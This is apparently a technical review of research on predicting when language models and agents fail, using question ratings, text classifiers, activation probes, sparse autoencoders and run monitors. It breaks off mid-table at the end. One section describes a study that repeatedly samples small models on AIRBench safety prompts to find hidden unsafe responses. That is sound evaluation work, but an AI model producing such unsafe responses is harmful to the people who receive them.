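The forest is small, but the failure predictor as a whole is not, because it needs a large language model to rate each new question first. Rating a question takes 18 requests. If the primary model is GPT-4o, the operator makes 18 requests to GPT-4o to predict the result of one.

Zhou and colleagues reply that the training questions need rating only once, because the same ratings can be used for every primary model. This makes the method more attractive for choosing among many models than for deciding whether to run one. The six-feature version also reduces the number of requests to five per question.

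A smaller model can do the rating, with some loss of accuracy. The supplement compares GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, another large model, and with LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has roughly a hundredth as many parameters.

| Source of the forecast | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, rated by GPT-4o | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Forest, rated by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
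| Forest, rated by LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict directly | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

The last two rows compare two uses of the same small model. Fine-tuning it to predict success worked better on familiar and new tasks. Having it rate the questions worked better on new benchmarks, but only by 0.022. So about 0.03 of the ratings' 0.055 advantage on new benchmarks depends on having a stronger rater.

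GPT-4o was the primary model whose failures were easiest to predict, whether the ratings came from GPT-4o itself, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA-3.1-8B. Its predictability therefore doesn't seem to come from its ratings reflecting its own weaknesses. On the questions that people also rated, GPT-4o's disagreements with them had almost no correlation with its failures, averaging −0.06 over the 18 scales. Correlations on individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, but each was based on only about 50 questions.

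### Reasoning models and the shortage of hard questions

Forecasts for reasoning models worsened most on new benchmarks. Their AUROC was on average 0.13 lower than on familiar tasks, compared with 0.05 lower for the other nine models. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.710.

The advantage over simpler methods almost disappeared as well. On new benchmarks, the average AUROC for the six reasoning models was 0.70 with all 19 features, 0.69 with the single difficulty rating and 0.68 with the fine-tuned LLaMA. For the two largest DeepSeek models, the single difficulty rating did slightly better than the 19 features.

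Zhou and colleagues say forecasts get worse on new material partly because 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands. A forest trained without a chemistry benchmark may have few examples of questions that require a lot of chemistry and little else. They expect a more varied set of questions to make forecasts as accurate on new benchmarks as on familiar ones, but they have not tested this.

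The other reason is that few questions were hard enough for the strongest models, which still answered many of the level 5 questions correctly. Because the scale stops at "5 or above", a tree cannot distinguish a question slightly too hard for most graduates from one that nearly every specialist would get wrong. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the top level into levels 5 to 10.

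The shortage of hard questions cannot fully explain the drop for o1, because the same shortage existed in the test on familiar tasks. It could contribute if the hardest questions were concentrated in a few benchmarks, because holding out one of those benchmarks would remove many of the failures the forest could learn from.

### Failures that the ratings cannot predict

According to the supplement, some results would remain unpredictable even with better questions. A model may guess a multiple-choice answer correctly or remember it from its training data. Many models also give different answers to the same question on different runs. The forest can partly account for luck and memory through the unguessability and atypicality ratings, but it cannot predict which run will go wrong.

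Failures caused by small changes in wording are particularly hard to predict from these ratings. Two phrasings of a question will usually have the same ratings, so the forest will give them the same score, even if the primary model answers only one correctly. A more consistent rater would not help, because the ratings describe the demands of the question, and a typo barely changes those.

Grading errors also make the forest look less accurate than it is, as Zhou and colleagues argue. They checked 100 grades by hand and found 98 correct. The size of the effect depends on how often the primary model fails. If 2% of o1's grades are wrong at random, about 11% of its recorded failures are actually correct answers. A perfect predictor would then have an AUROC of about 0.94, and the forest's 0.853 on familiar tasks would be about 0.90 with correct grades. On new benchmarks, the same correction would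 raise the figure for o1 only from 0.71 to about 0.74, so most of the shortfall there has other causes.

Grading errors would matter much more for a stronger model. All 15 primary models date from January 2025 or earlier, and Microsoft's summary mentions GPT-5's reasoning but gives no figure for how well the method predicts that model's failures. If a newer model scored 95% on these questions and 2% of the grades were still wrong, nearly two in five of its recorded failures would be grading mistakes, and even a perfect predictor would have an AUROC of only about 0.81.

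## Predicting language model failures from the text of the question

Rating a question on all the ADeLe scales takes 18 requests to a large language model. It takes much less computation to convert the question's text directly into numbers and train a simple classifier on them. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this approach on 41 primary models. Most of the predictors were little better than guessing.

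### How the text becomes features

*100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) compared four ways of representing a question. The simplest records how often each word occurs, relative to its frequency in the training questions. Two others average the word embeddings from Word2vec or FastText, like those in the ADeLe study. The fourth uses an OpenAI embedding model to convert the whole question into 3,072 numbers, of which the first 1,024 were enough. The OpenAI embeddings usually gave the best predictions on familiar kinds of question, but the simpler representations often did better on unfamiliar kinds.

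*PredictaBoard* also uses four text representations. It combines each one with three simple classifiers, which gives 12 failure predictors for each primary model and 492 model-predictor pairs in total. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the predictors on one part of MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions with up to ten answer options, and tested them on another part. For 38 of the primary models, they also tested the predictors on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that earlier language models did badly on.

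### The predictably valid region

The benchmark's main score, the predictably valid region, is the largest share of questions an operator can accept within a fixed error tolerance. Suppose a predictor ranks ten questions from most to least likely to succeed, and the primary model gets the fifth, eighth and tenth wrong.

| Questions accepted, from the top | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
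| Wrong answers among them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Error rate | 0% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 22% | 30% |

With a tolerance of 20%, the operator can accept seven questions, so the region is 70%. With a tolerance of 10%, it is 40%.

If the wrong answer in fifth place had been in first place instead, the region at a tolerance of 20% would still be 70%, but the region at 10% would be zero, because every group that includes the first question has an error rate of at least 14%. Each accepted mistake requires at least four correct answers at a tolerance of 20%, nine at 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. To meet a strict tolerance, the predictor must therefore make almost no mistakes at the top of its ranking.

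The region also depends on the primary model's accuracy. If the model is right 85% of the time and its predictor only guesses, the region is 100% at a tolerance of 20% and roughly zero at 10%. If the model is right only 60% of the time but its predictor is perfect, the region is at least 60% at any tolerance.

The cut-off in the example was chosen using the correct answers. An operator has to choose it before knowing them, so the error rate in use may exceed the tolerance.

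### Results on the two benchmarks

On new MMLU-Pro questions, the best predictors reached an AUROC of about 0.7, and most were close to 0.5. The best pairs of model and predictor still had a large predictably valid region at a tolerance of 20%. The region shrank sharply at 10% and 5% and was close to zero at stricter tolerances.

An AUROC of 0.7 is enough to produce this pattern. As an illustration, suppose a primary model is right on 70% of questions, and the predictor's scores for successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.7. The operator could then accept these shares:

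| Tolerated error | Share of questions accepted |
|---|---|
| 30% | 100% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 5% | 1% |
| 1% | Almost none |

According to the PredictaBoard website, the best pairs consistently included primary models with high average accuracy, but their ranking changed with the tolerance. The best pair at a 20% tolerance may therefore not be the best at 5%.

Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, and different pairs performed best, so good results on familiar questions were a poor guide to which predictor would work on new tasks.

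### Small language models as predictors

Pacchiardi and colleagues fine-tuned small language models to predict success. These models can learn from the wording of a question instead of a fixed list of numbers, but they were not competitive with the simple classifiers.

In the ADeLe study, by contrast, a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.840 on familiar tasks. That test pooled 63 tasks of very different difficulty, so recognising the task helped a great deal. MMLU-Pro questions differ in subject but share a format, so a predictor has less information to use.

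Larger predictors may not solve the problem either. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models with about 70 billion parameters to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, correctly. Given only the question, the fine-tuned models were right 77.6% and 78.2% of the time. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate. The fine-tuned models may still have ranked the questions better than chance.

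The primary model can be asked to forecast its own success without any training, but its forecasts may be too optimistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from three families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it, and every model overestimated its success rate.

Zhou and colleagues used a random forest to predict GPT-3's success at data wrangling with an AUROC above 0.9, which seems to contradict the PredictaBoard results. They left the use of a small language model for future work, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues cite the study as showing that smaller language models can predict the performance of larger ones.

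Performance on their task was also easier to predict. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 56% with one worked example in the prompt to almost 90% with ten, so a predictor could do fairly well by counting the examples. Withholding the primary model's identity and size from the predictor lowered the AUROC over all 26 models from about 0.92 to 0.87.

Zhou and colleagues also put the predictor to a less demanding use, rejecting only the prompts on which the forest gave GPT-3 less than a 1% chance of success. This removed 5,340 prompts, including 46% of all failures, and lost 226 correct answers, less than 2% of the total. Each forecast took only about 1,450 comparisons, so rejecting these prompts saved computation overall.

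GPT-3 still got 31% of the remaining prompts wrong. Rejecting hopeless prompts saves computation, but it isn't enough for a predictably valid region at 5%, which requires finding prompts that are nearly certain to succeed. The forest was also overconfident in rejecting prompts, since 4% of those would have succeeded.

### Moving a predictor to a new model

When an operator replaces the primary model, a predictor trained on the old model's results may not suit the new one. Training a new predictor the same way requires running the new model on thousands of questions. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo reduced the number of questions to about 100.

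The method starts from a record of how older models did on a large set of questions. The builder picks 100 of these as reference questions. Each row of training data describes one older model and one question. It contains the model's results on the 100 reference questions, along with either the question's embedding or its similarity to each reference question. The classifier learns to predict whether the model got the question right. To use it on a new model, the operator runs the model on the 100 reference questions and enters the results.

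Given the similarities between questions, the classifier can learn that a model tends to fail on questions close to ones it has already failed. If the new model gets most of the reference questions about probability wrong, the classifier will predict a lower chance that the model answers another probability question correctly.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo tested the method on two collections of questions. In KindsOfReasoning, which has 37,529 questions from 22 datasets, the classifier learned from older OpenAI models and had to predict the results of four versions of GPT-4. In the second collection, a subset of HELM-Lite with 4,285 questions, the new models came from Anthropic and Meta.

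On familiar kinds of question, the method did only slightly worse than predictors trained on the new model's own results, which needed about 26,000 answers from each model in KindsOfReasoning. Using more than 100 reference questions improved the predictions little, and elaborate ways of choosing the questions generally did no better than picking them at random.

The method was much less reliable out of distribution. In seven further tests, the researchers held out whole groups of datasets, such as all those on arithmetic or on cause and effect. In four of these tests, the method did worse than at least one of two simpler methods. One ignored the new model and treated all the older ones as a single model, while the other used only the new model's 100 results. With randomly chosen reference questions, some AUROCs on arithmetic were below 0.4, which is worse than guessing.

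Using only 100 questions did not cause most of this loss. Predictors trained on thousands of the new model's own results also did poorly in several of the seven tests. Sometimes they did worse than predictors trained on the 100 results alone, which suggests that they had learned patterns specific to the training datasets. The researchers also chose among classifiers using questions similar to the training data, which may have favoured classifiers that overfitted.

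Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with predictors that also read the primary model's answer. A predictor trained on eight models worked well on models it had not seen but less well on new datasets. They could correct its probabilities on a new dataset using 5% of the data.

### Failures that appear only with repeated sampling

All these predictors learn from a record that marks each answer right or wrong, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model fails on a prompt with probability p each time, independently, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N answers is:

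1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model fails on a prompt 2% of the time, five answers will include a failure only about 10% of the time, while 150 answers will include one 95% of the time. A prompt with no failures in a small sample may therefore still be risky.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tried to predict which prompts would lead to failures with more sampling. They used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and counted an unsafe response as a failure. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered each prompt five times.

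The predictor was a boosted ensemble of 120 small decision trees. Its features were 1,024 embedding values and 35 simple measures of the text, such as its length and punctuation. Each answer was a separate training example, so a prompt the model failed twice in five attempts contributed two failures and three successes. The data split kept prompts with the same intent together.

Broadwater and Broadwater then took the prompts that had produced no failures in five answers, ranked them by predicted risk, and checked the ranking against a separate run of 150 answers per prompt.

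| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failures in five answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, failed at least once in 150 answers | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Failed among the riskiest tenth | 201 of 493 (40.8%) | 40 of 561 (7.1%) |
| Share of hidden failures in the riskiest tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

A tester who resampled only the highest-scoring tenth of the prompts would find about 2.5 times as many hidden failures for Qwen as one who chose the same number at random, and 1.9 times as many for Gemma. About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside that tenth, so a low score does not mean that a prompt is safe.

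The predictor can use failures on similar prompts to find risk in prompts that have not failed. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest known failures did almost as well as the predictor, finding 2.4 times as many hidden failures as chance. Logistic regression on the same features as the tree ensemble found only 1.6 times as many as chance.

The average failure rate did not reveal these failures. Qwen's rate was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, although the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554.

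### How random answers cap the score

If chance partly decides whether the primary model fails, even the best possible predictor will make mistakes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each easy question and a 50% chance of failing each hard one, with equal numbers of both. The best possible predictor would rank every hard question above every easy one. But the model will answer some hard questions correctly and fail some easy ones, so the predictor's AUROC will be only 0.74. If every question had the same chance of failure, no predictor could do better than 0.5.

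Romero-Alvarado and colleagues likewise write that an ideal predictor's remaining error would come only from randomness in the primary model. Asking the primary model each question several times gives the predictor better estimates of the probability of a correct answer to learn from, but the randomness still limits how well it can predict any single answer.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo suggest that randomness may also limit prediction on new kinds of question. It probably explains little of the poor performance in their own tests, because they ran the primary models at a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always repeats its answer. The features used for prediction seem a more likely cause, since the 19 ratings in the ADeLe study predicted failures on new benchmarks better than the text did.

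### How grading errors cap the score

GPT-4o-mini graded the AIRBench responses. One of the researchers graded 200 of them without seeing the model's grades, and 80% of the grades matched.

| | Person: failure | Person: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: failure | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Judge: no failure | 23 | 87 | 110 |

As with o1 in the ADeLe study, random grading errors lower the measured AUROC:

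measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − α − β)

Here α is the share of recorded failures that are really successes, and β is the share of recorded successes that are really failures. If the person's grades are correct, α is 17/90 and β is 23/110. A perfect predictor would then have a measured AUROC of about 0.80, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 would have a measured AUROC of 0.62.

These figures apply only to the 200 responses. The person marked 48% of them as failures, whereas the judge recorded failure rates of 7.5% for Qwen and 0.6% for Gemma over the full benchmark. The cap for the full benchmark could be higher or lower.

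Judging safety is harder than checking facts. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an automated judge agreed with a person on 98% to 100% of answers to factual questions, depending on question type. If 2% of recorded failures and 2% of recorded successes were wrong, a predictor's measured score would be capped at 0.98.

Random grading errors lower every predictor's expected score but do not change which predictor is best. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) describes an earlier proof that the ideal solution when training for the highest AUROC is the same with or without these errors. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) points out that the errors can still make this solution harder to find when data is limited.

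Systematic errors can instead make a predictor look better than it is, because the same judge graded the five answers used for training and the 150 used for checking. For example, if the judge regularly marked safe answers about computer security as unsafe, the predictor would learn to flag prompts on that subject, and the check would count those flags as correct.

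## Predicting failure from a model's internal activations

A predictor that reads only the question has the same input for two language models, even when only one of them will answer correctly, but the models' activations differ. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token (a word or part of a word), often several thousand per token. At the end of the question, they can reflect everything the model has read, and they exist before it writes any of its answer.

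A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of one layer's activations at one token. Using the probe requires one pass of the primary model through the question, which takes far less compute than generating a long answer.

### Probes against text classifiers

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared a simple probe with a text classifier. The probe's weights were the model's average activations on questions it answered correctly minus its average activations on questions it got wrong. The text classifier was a logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings of the question. Both were trained only on trivia questions. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over six primary models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

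| Test questions | Text classifier | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The text classifier did better on new trivia for five of the six models, but the probe did better in 23 of 24 comparisons on the next four sets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think the text classifier relied on links between wording and success that hold only for trivia. Neither method was much better than guessing on GSM8K, where the model has to reason through several steps. The probe needed only 160 trivia questions to give robust results.

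### Probes trained on mathematics and code

A probe trained on mathematics predicts failure better on mathematics than on other tasks. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and for several smaller models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. The tasks included competition mathematics (MATH, AMC and AIME), grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and programming. For most of the mathematics results, the model being probed answered each problem five times, and its most common answer counted as its response.

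The builder has to choose which layer and token to read activations from. Chat models add a few fixed tokens after the user's question to mark the start of the reply. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each layer at each of these tokens, kept the one that did best on validation problems, and ran it once on the test problems. The best layer varied with both model and task. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, it was layer 15 for MATH and layer 10 for AIME.

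On the 5,000 MATH test problems, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.84 and 0.86 for GPT-OSS-20B and the two Qwen mathematics models. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.06 to 0.08 lower, and one based only on question length scored about 0.7 for the Qwen models. The gap was smaller on programming problems. For one DeepSeek model, the word-frequency classifier scored slightly higher than the probe (0.83 against 0.81). Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test a classifier based on text embeddings, which would have been a stronger baseline.

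### When the model reasons for longer

Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting from low to high increased its accuracy on MATH from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's average AUROC over three test sets fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network using the same kind of activations scored 0.76 at the high setting.

Lugoloobi and colleagues offer two explanations. The activations may still contain the signal at the high setting, but in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Or longer reasoning may strengthen a different signal, how hard the problem is for people. At higher settings, the length of the model's reasoning correlates more closely with human difficulty, even on problems the model can solve reliably. Probes trained to predict human difficulty on AMC problems did about equally well at all three settings, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.84. For probes predicting the model's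 own success rate, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

The separate results show how little evidence there is for the first explanation.

| Test set | Problems | Linear, low | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Neural network, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
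| Average | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The neural network did worse than the linear probe on the two large test sets, so its higher average comes entirely from AIME. At the high setting, GPT-OSS-20B solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems. That leaves only 56 pairs of a solved and a failed problem to rank, and random guessing would often score below 0.3 or above 0.7. In predicting the success rate on AMC problems, the neural network's correlation at the high setting was only 0.11, so it did not recover the lost signal there either.

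The weakening itself is better supported, though it is smaller than it appears from the averages. Excluding AIME, the linear probe's average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. Its AUROC fell steadily from 0.79 to 0.69 on 2,975 AMC problems but did not fall on MATH. Training a model to reason may also weaken the probe. Among models built from Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored 0.84 on MATH for the ordinary chat version and 0.74 for the version trained on DeepSeek's reasoning.

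Another, simpler possible reason is that the probe reads the activations before the reasoning starts, and the longer a model reasons, the more can happen after that to determine whether it succeeds.

### Routing questions between models

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to choose which of five options should answer each question: GPT-OSS-20B at its three settings or one of two smaller models. Each option i has its own probe, which gives a probability of success p̂ᵢ. The router picks the option with the highest value of:

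p̂ᵢ − λĉᵢ

Here ĉᵢ is the option's average cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has an 85% chance of success and a cost of 0.1, while an expensive one has a 92% chance and a cost of 1. With λ = 0.1, they score 0.84 and 0.82, so the question goes to the cheap model. With λ = 0.02, it goes to the expensive one.

On MATH, the router with λ = 0.1 reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, including the cost of reading each question with every model. Using the high setting for every question gave 92.0% for $40.00, so the router saved about 70%. However, the medium setting alone gave 91.4% for $11.78, only 0.7 points less than the router and $0.78 cheaper. When cost was ignored, the router reached 93.1%, more than any single option, because the models fail on different problems. Perfect predictions would have given 95.7% for $6.44.

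Routing did not help on GSM8K. The smaller Qwen model alone got 94.5% for $0.43, and the router needed $0.47 to match it.

### How much the activations add

A probe can succeed only by detecting that a question is hard, which may also be detectable from simple features of the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with the best of four classifiers that used only information about the question. On one set of factual questions, a probe on the activations of Qwen3-1.7B was less than three percentage points more accurate than the classifier. On two other sets, probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B were 21 to 25 points more accurate. One possible reason for the difference is that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they had confidently answered wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 describe no such step.

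In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. Four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success under transfer better than any probe that read the activations before the answer.

Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this on logic problems with a 2.6-billion-parameter model. A probe read the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning and scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detected more than difficulty. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which suggests that much of the signal was also in the text.

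The advantage of using activations is also small at the end of the reasoning. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 reasoning models in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. A neural network using the activations had an AUROC of 0.81, while boosted trees using 11 features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.77 and 0.78.

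### FailSAE and nameable features

People can rarely interpret the individual numbers in a list of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to convert the list into a much longer one, where most numbers are near zero, and to reconstruct the original from it. Because each input activates only a few of the features in the longer list, some features correspond to things people can name, such as an acoustic guitar.

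*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses such features to predict the failures of CLIP, a model that classifies a photograph by choosing the label text that fits it best. For each image, FailSAE averages each of its autoencoder's 49,152 features over the parts of the image and keeps the 300 largest averages. A five-layer neural network then predicts one of four outcomes: a correct answer, a failure on an unaltered image, a failure caused by corruption such as blur, or a failure caused by an adversarial attack (a change designed to fool the model). The last stage of training updates the autoencoder and the network together, using CLIP's failures.

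| Images | AUROC, any failure | Accuracy, four outcomes | Average recall, four outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 88.0% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 76.3% | 68.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.814 | 73.0% | 67.2% |

Ma and colleagues do not give separate scores for the three kinds of failure, but FailSAE's average recall gives a rough idea of them. This is the share of each outcome that FailSAE identifies correctly, averaged over correct answers and the three kinds of failure. If FailSAE recognised 95% of the correct answers on CIFAR-10, its recall for the three kinds of failure would average about 57%. It may still have detected many of the other failures but assigned them to the wrong kind.

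They do report separately how the features change, counting how many of the 1,000 most often active features were specific to a few classes of object and how many were ambiguous or related to style.

| CLIP's result | Class-specific | Ambiguous or style-related |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 703 | 297 |
| Ordinary failure | 586 | 414 |
| Failure under corruption | 616 | 384 |
| Failure under attack | 627 | 373 |

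The shift is in the same direction for all three kinds of failure and is largest for ordinary failures. These results are totals over many images, so they do not show that an individual failure can be recognised this way.

The test failures seem to have come from the same sources as the training failures. Ma and colleagues made the training set with four corruptions (speckle noise, blur, spatter and saturation) and two attacks. They made the test set by using a "similar process" on other images, and they name no new corruption or attack. They call the corrupted images out-of-distribution because such images are unusual for CLIP, but the failure predictor was trained on images like them. The results therefore do not show how FailSAE would perform on fog or on an attack missing from its training set.

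The dataset follows the design of *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (Han and Zhang, 2024), which ran the harder test by training predictors on one source of failure and testing them on others. These predictors read the image itself. Training on adversarial images helped most. FailSAE had a higher AUROC than Han and Zhang's predictor on all three image sets, by 0.02 to 0.05, but only in the test on sources of failure seen in training.

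### Whether sparse features help

In FailSAE's own comparison, a predictor that read CLIP's ordinary activations had AUROCs 0.16 to 0.17 lower than FailSAE's. This seems to conflict with *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested sparse features on 113 classification tasks. Adding sparse features to the available methods slightly lowered average performance, and classifiers that used them often did worse than logistic regression on the ordinary activations when the test data differed from the training data.

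The extra training probably explains much of the difference, since Kantamneni and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders. Without the final stage of training on failures, FailSAE's lead over ordinary activations shrinks to about 0.05. Ma and colleagues did not train a non-sparse layer on the failures in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain depends on sparsity. FailSAE also averages over the whole image, while Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the last token of a text.

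FailSAE is also only partly interpretable. Ma and colleagues examined the 5% of features with the strongest average activation and found that only 25.5% of them corresponded to a consistent class of object, up from 18.6% without the training on failures. Even when the features can be named, the five-layer network that combines them is hard to follow.

### Access, retraining and explanation

Building a probe usually requires the primary model's weights, which customers of a commercial service do not have. A new primary model generally also needs a new probe, because the thousandth activation in a layer of one model has no fixed relation to the thousandth in another, and the layers may differ in size. Closely related models can be an exception, since Kirin's probes for ranking finished answers worked on other versions of the same model without retraining. Predictors that read the image instead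 of the activations avoid this problem, and Han and Zhang found that a predictor trained on one classifier's failures could also predict the failures of another.

A linear probe's weights can be inspected, but they do not explain why the model fails, because very different weights can serve the same purpose. Kazei used three methods to find a direction in the activations of Qwen3-1.7B that separates refusals from wrong answers. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing the activations along any of them made the model begin most of its wrong answers with a refusal instead.

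Two predictors can also produce opposite rankings from the same activations. Subhnil and colleagues compared wrong answers that had become unrecoverable partway through the reasoning with others that further attempts could still have corrected. One of their neural networks gave the unrecoverable answer the higher predicted chance of being correct in 76% of pairs, and another did so in 40%. The networks were trained differently, so neither ranking can be assumed to reflect how the primary model itself represents its mistakes.

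## Predicting which runs of an AI agent will fail

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. A long run that fails can waste a lot of computation. Several research groups have therefore built monitors that read a run as it unfolds and predict whether it will fail. If a monitor predicts failure, the operator can stop the run, restart it or hand the task to a person. Published monitors often have AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94.

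The same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether monitors can tell successful attempts at a task from failed ones, or only hard tasks from easy ones.

### How to score 0.90 without seeing a run

Their example uses two software issues from Django, a framework for building websites. An agent attempts each issue ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor gives every run on the easy issue a failure score of 0.1 and every run on the hard one 0.9, without looking at what the agent did. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs.

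| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Higher score | Pairs credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard issue | Easy issue | 9 × 9 = 81 | Failure | 81 |
| Easy issue | Hard issue | 1 × 1 = 1 | Success | 0 |
| Easy issue | Easy issue | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard issue | Hard issue | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Total | | 100 | | 90 |

The AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90, but the predictor gives every run on the same issue the same score, so the AUROC within each issue is 0.50. The predictor is useful for choosing which issue to work on, but it gives the operator no new information once a run has started.

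Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split the overall, or pooled, AUROC into two parts:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. In the example, w is 0.18 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

As the number of tasks grows, w shrinks quickly, because the number of cross-task pairs grows with the square of the number of tasks. With 250 issues like each of the two above, only 4,500 of 6.25 million pairs, or 0.07%, would come from the same issue. In the real collections, more than 99.93% of pairs were cross-task. At that share, a monitor that improved from guessing to perfect ranking within every task would raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

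### What a predictor can learn from the task alone

To measure the within-task part, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used five sets of recorded runs in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. The last column gives the share of model–task combinations with at least one success and one failure. Only these combinations count towards within-task AUROC.

| Source of the runs | Runs | Tasks | Models | Mixed results |
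|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama 3 models | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 21.9% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 | 40.6% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 34.8% |

LiveClawBench covers assistant tasks in ten domains, and the other sets consist of software issues.

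As a reference point, a "difficulty oracle" scored each run by how often the same model had failed its other attempts at the task, without using any data from the run itself. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on SWE-agent and 0.974 on SWE-rebench, higher than that of the published monitors. On LiveClawBench, the same kind of record had an AUROC of 0.894, and adding features of the whole current run raised this only to 0.923.

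The oracle needs earlier attempts at the task. For tasks nobody has attempted, a predictor that used the issue's text and the name of the software project scored only 0.60 on SWE-agent and 0.62 on SWE-rebench. But on LiveClawBench, a predictor that used the difficulty grade and subject the benchmark's makers had assigned to each task scored 0.826.

A predictor can also score well by recognising weak models. Shi and Assunção compared runs by different models on the same issue, and their monitors ranked about 60% of the pairs correctly. A predictor given only the identity of the model behind each run ranked 72% correctly. When the weaker model had succeeded and the stronger one had failed, the monitors were right only about 42% of the time, so they seem to have learned mainly which model was weaker. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only runs by the same model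 on the same task.

### How early monitors do within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained logistic regressions and boosted trees on the first few turns of each run. The features included message lengths, error words, repetition and the variety of tools used. No task appeared in both the training and test data. These are the results on SWE-agent:

| Turns seen | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
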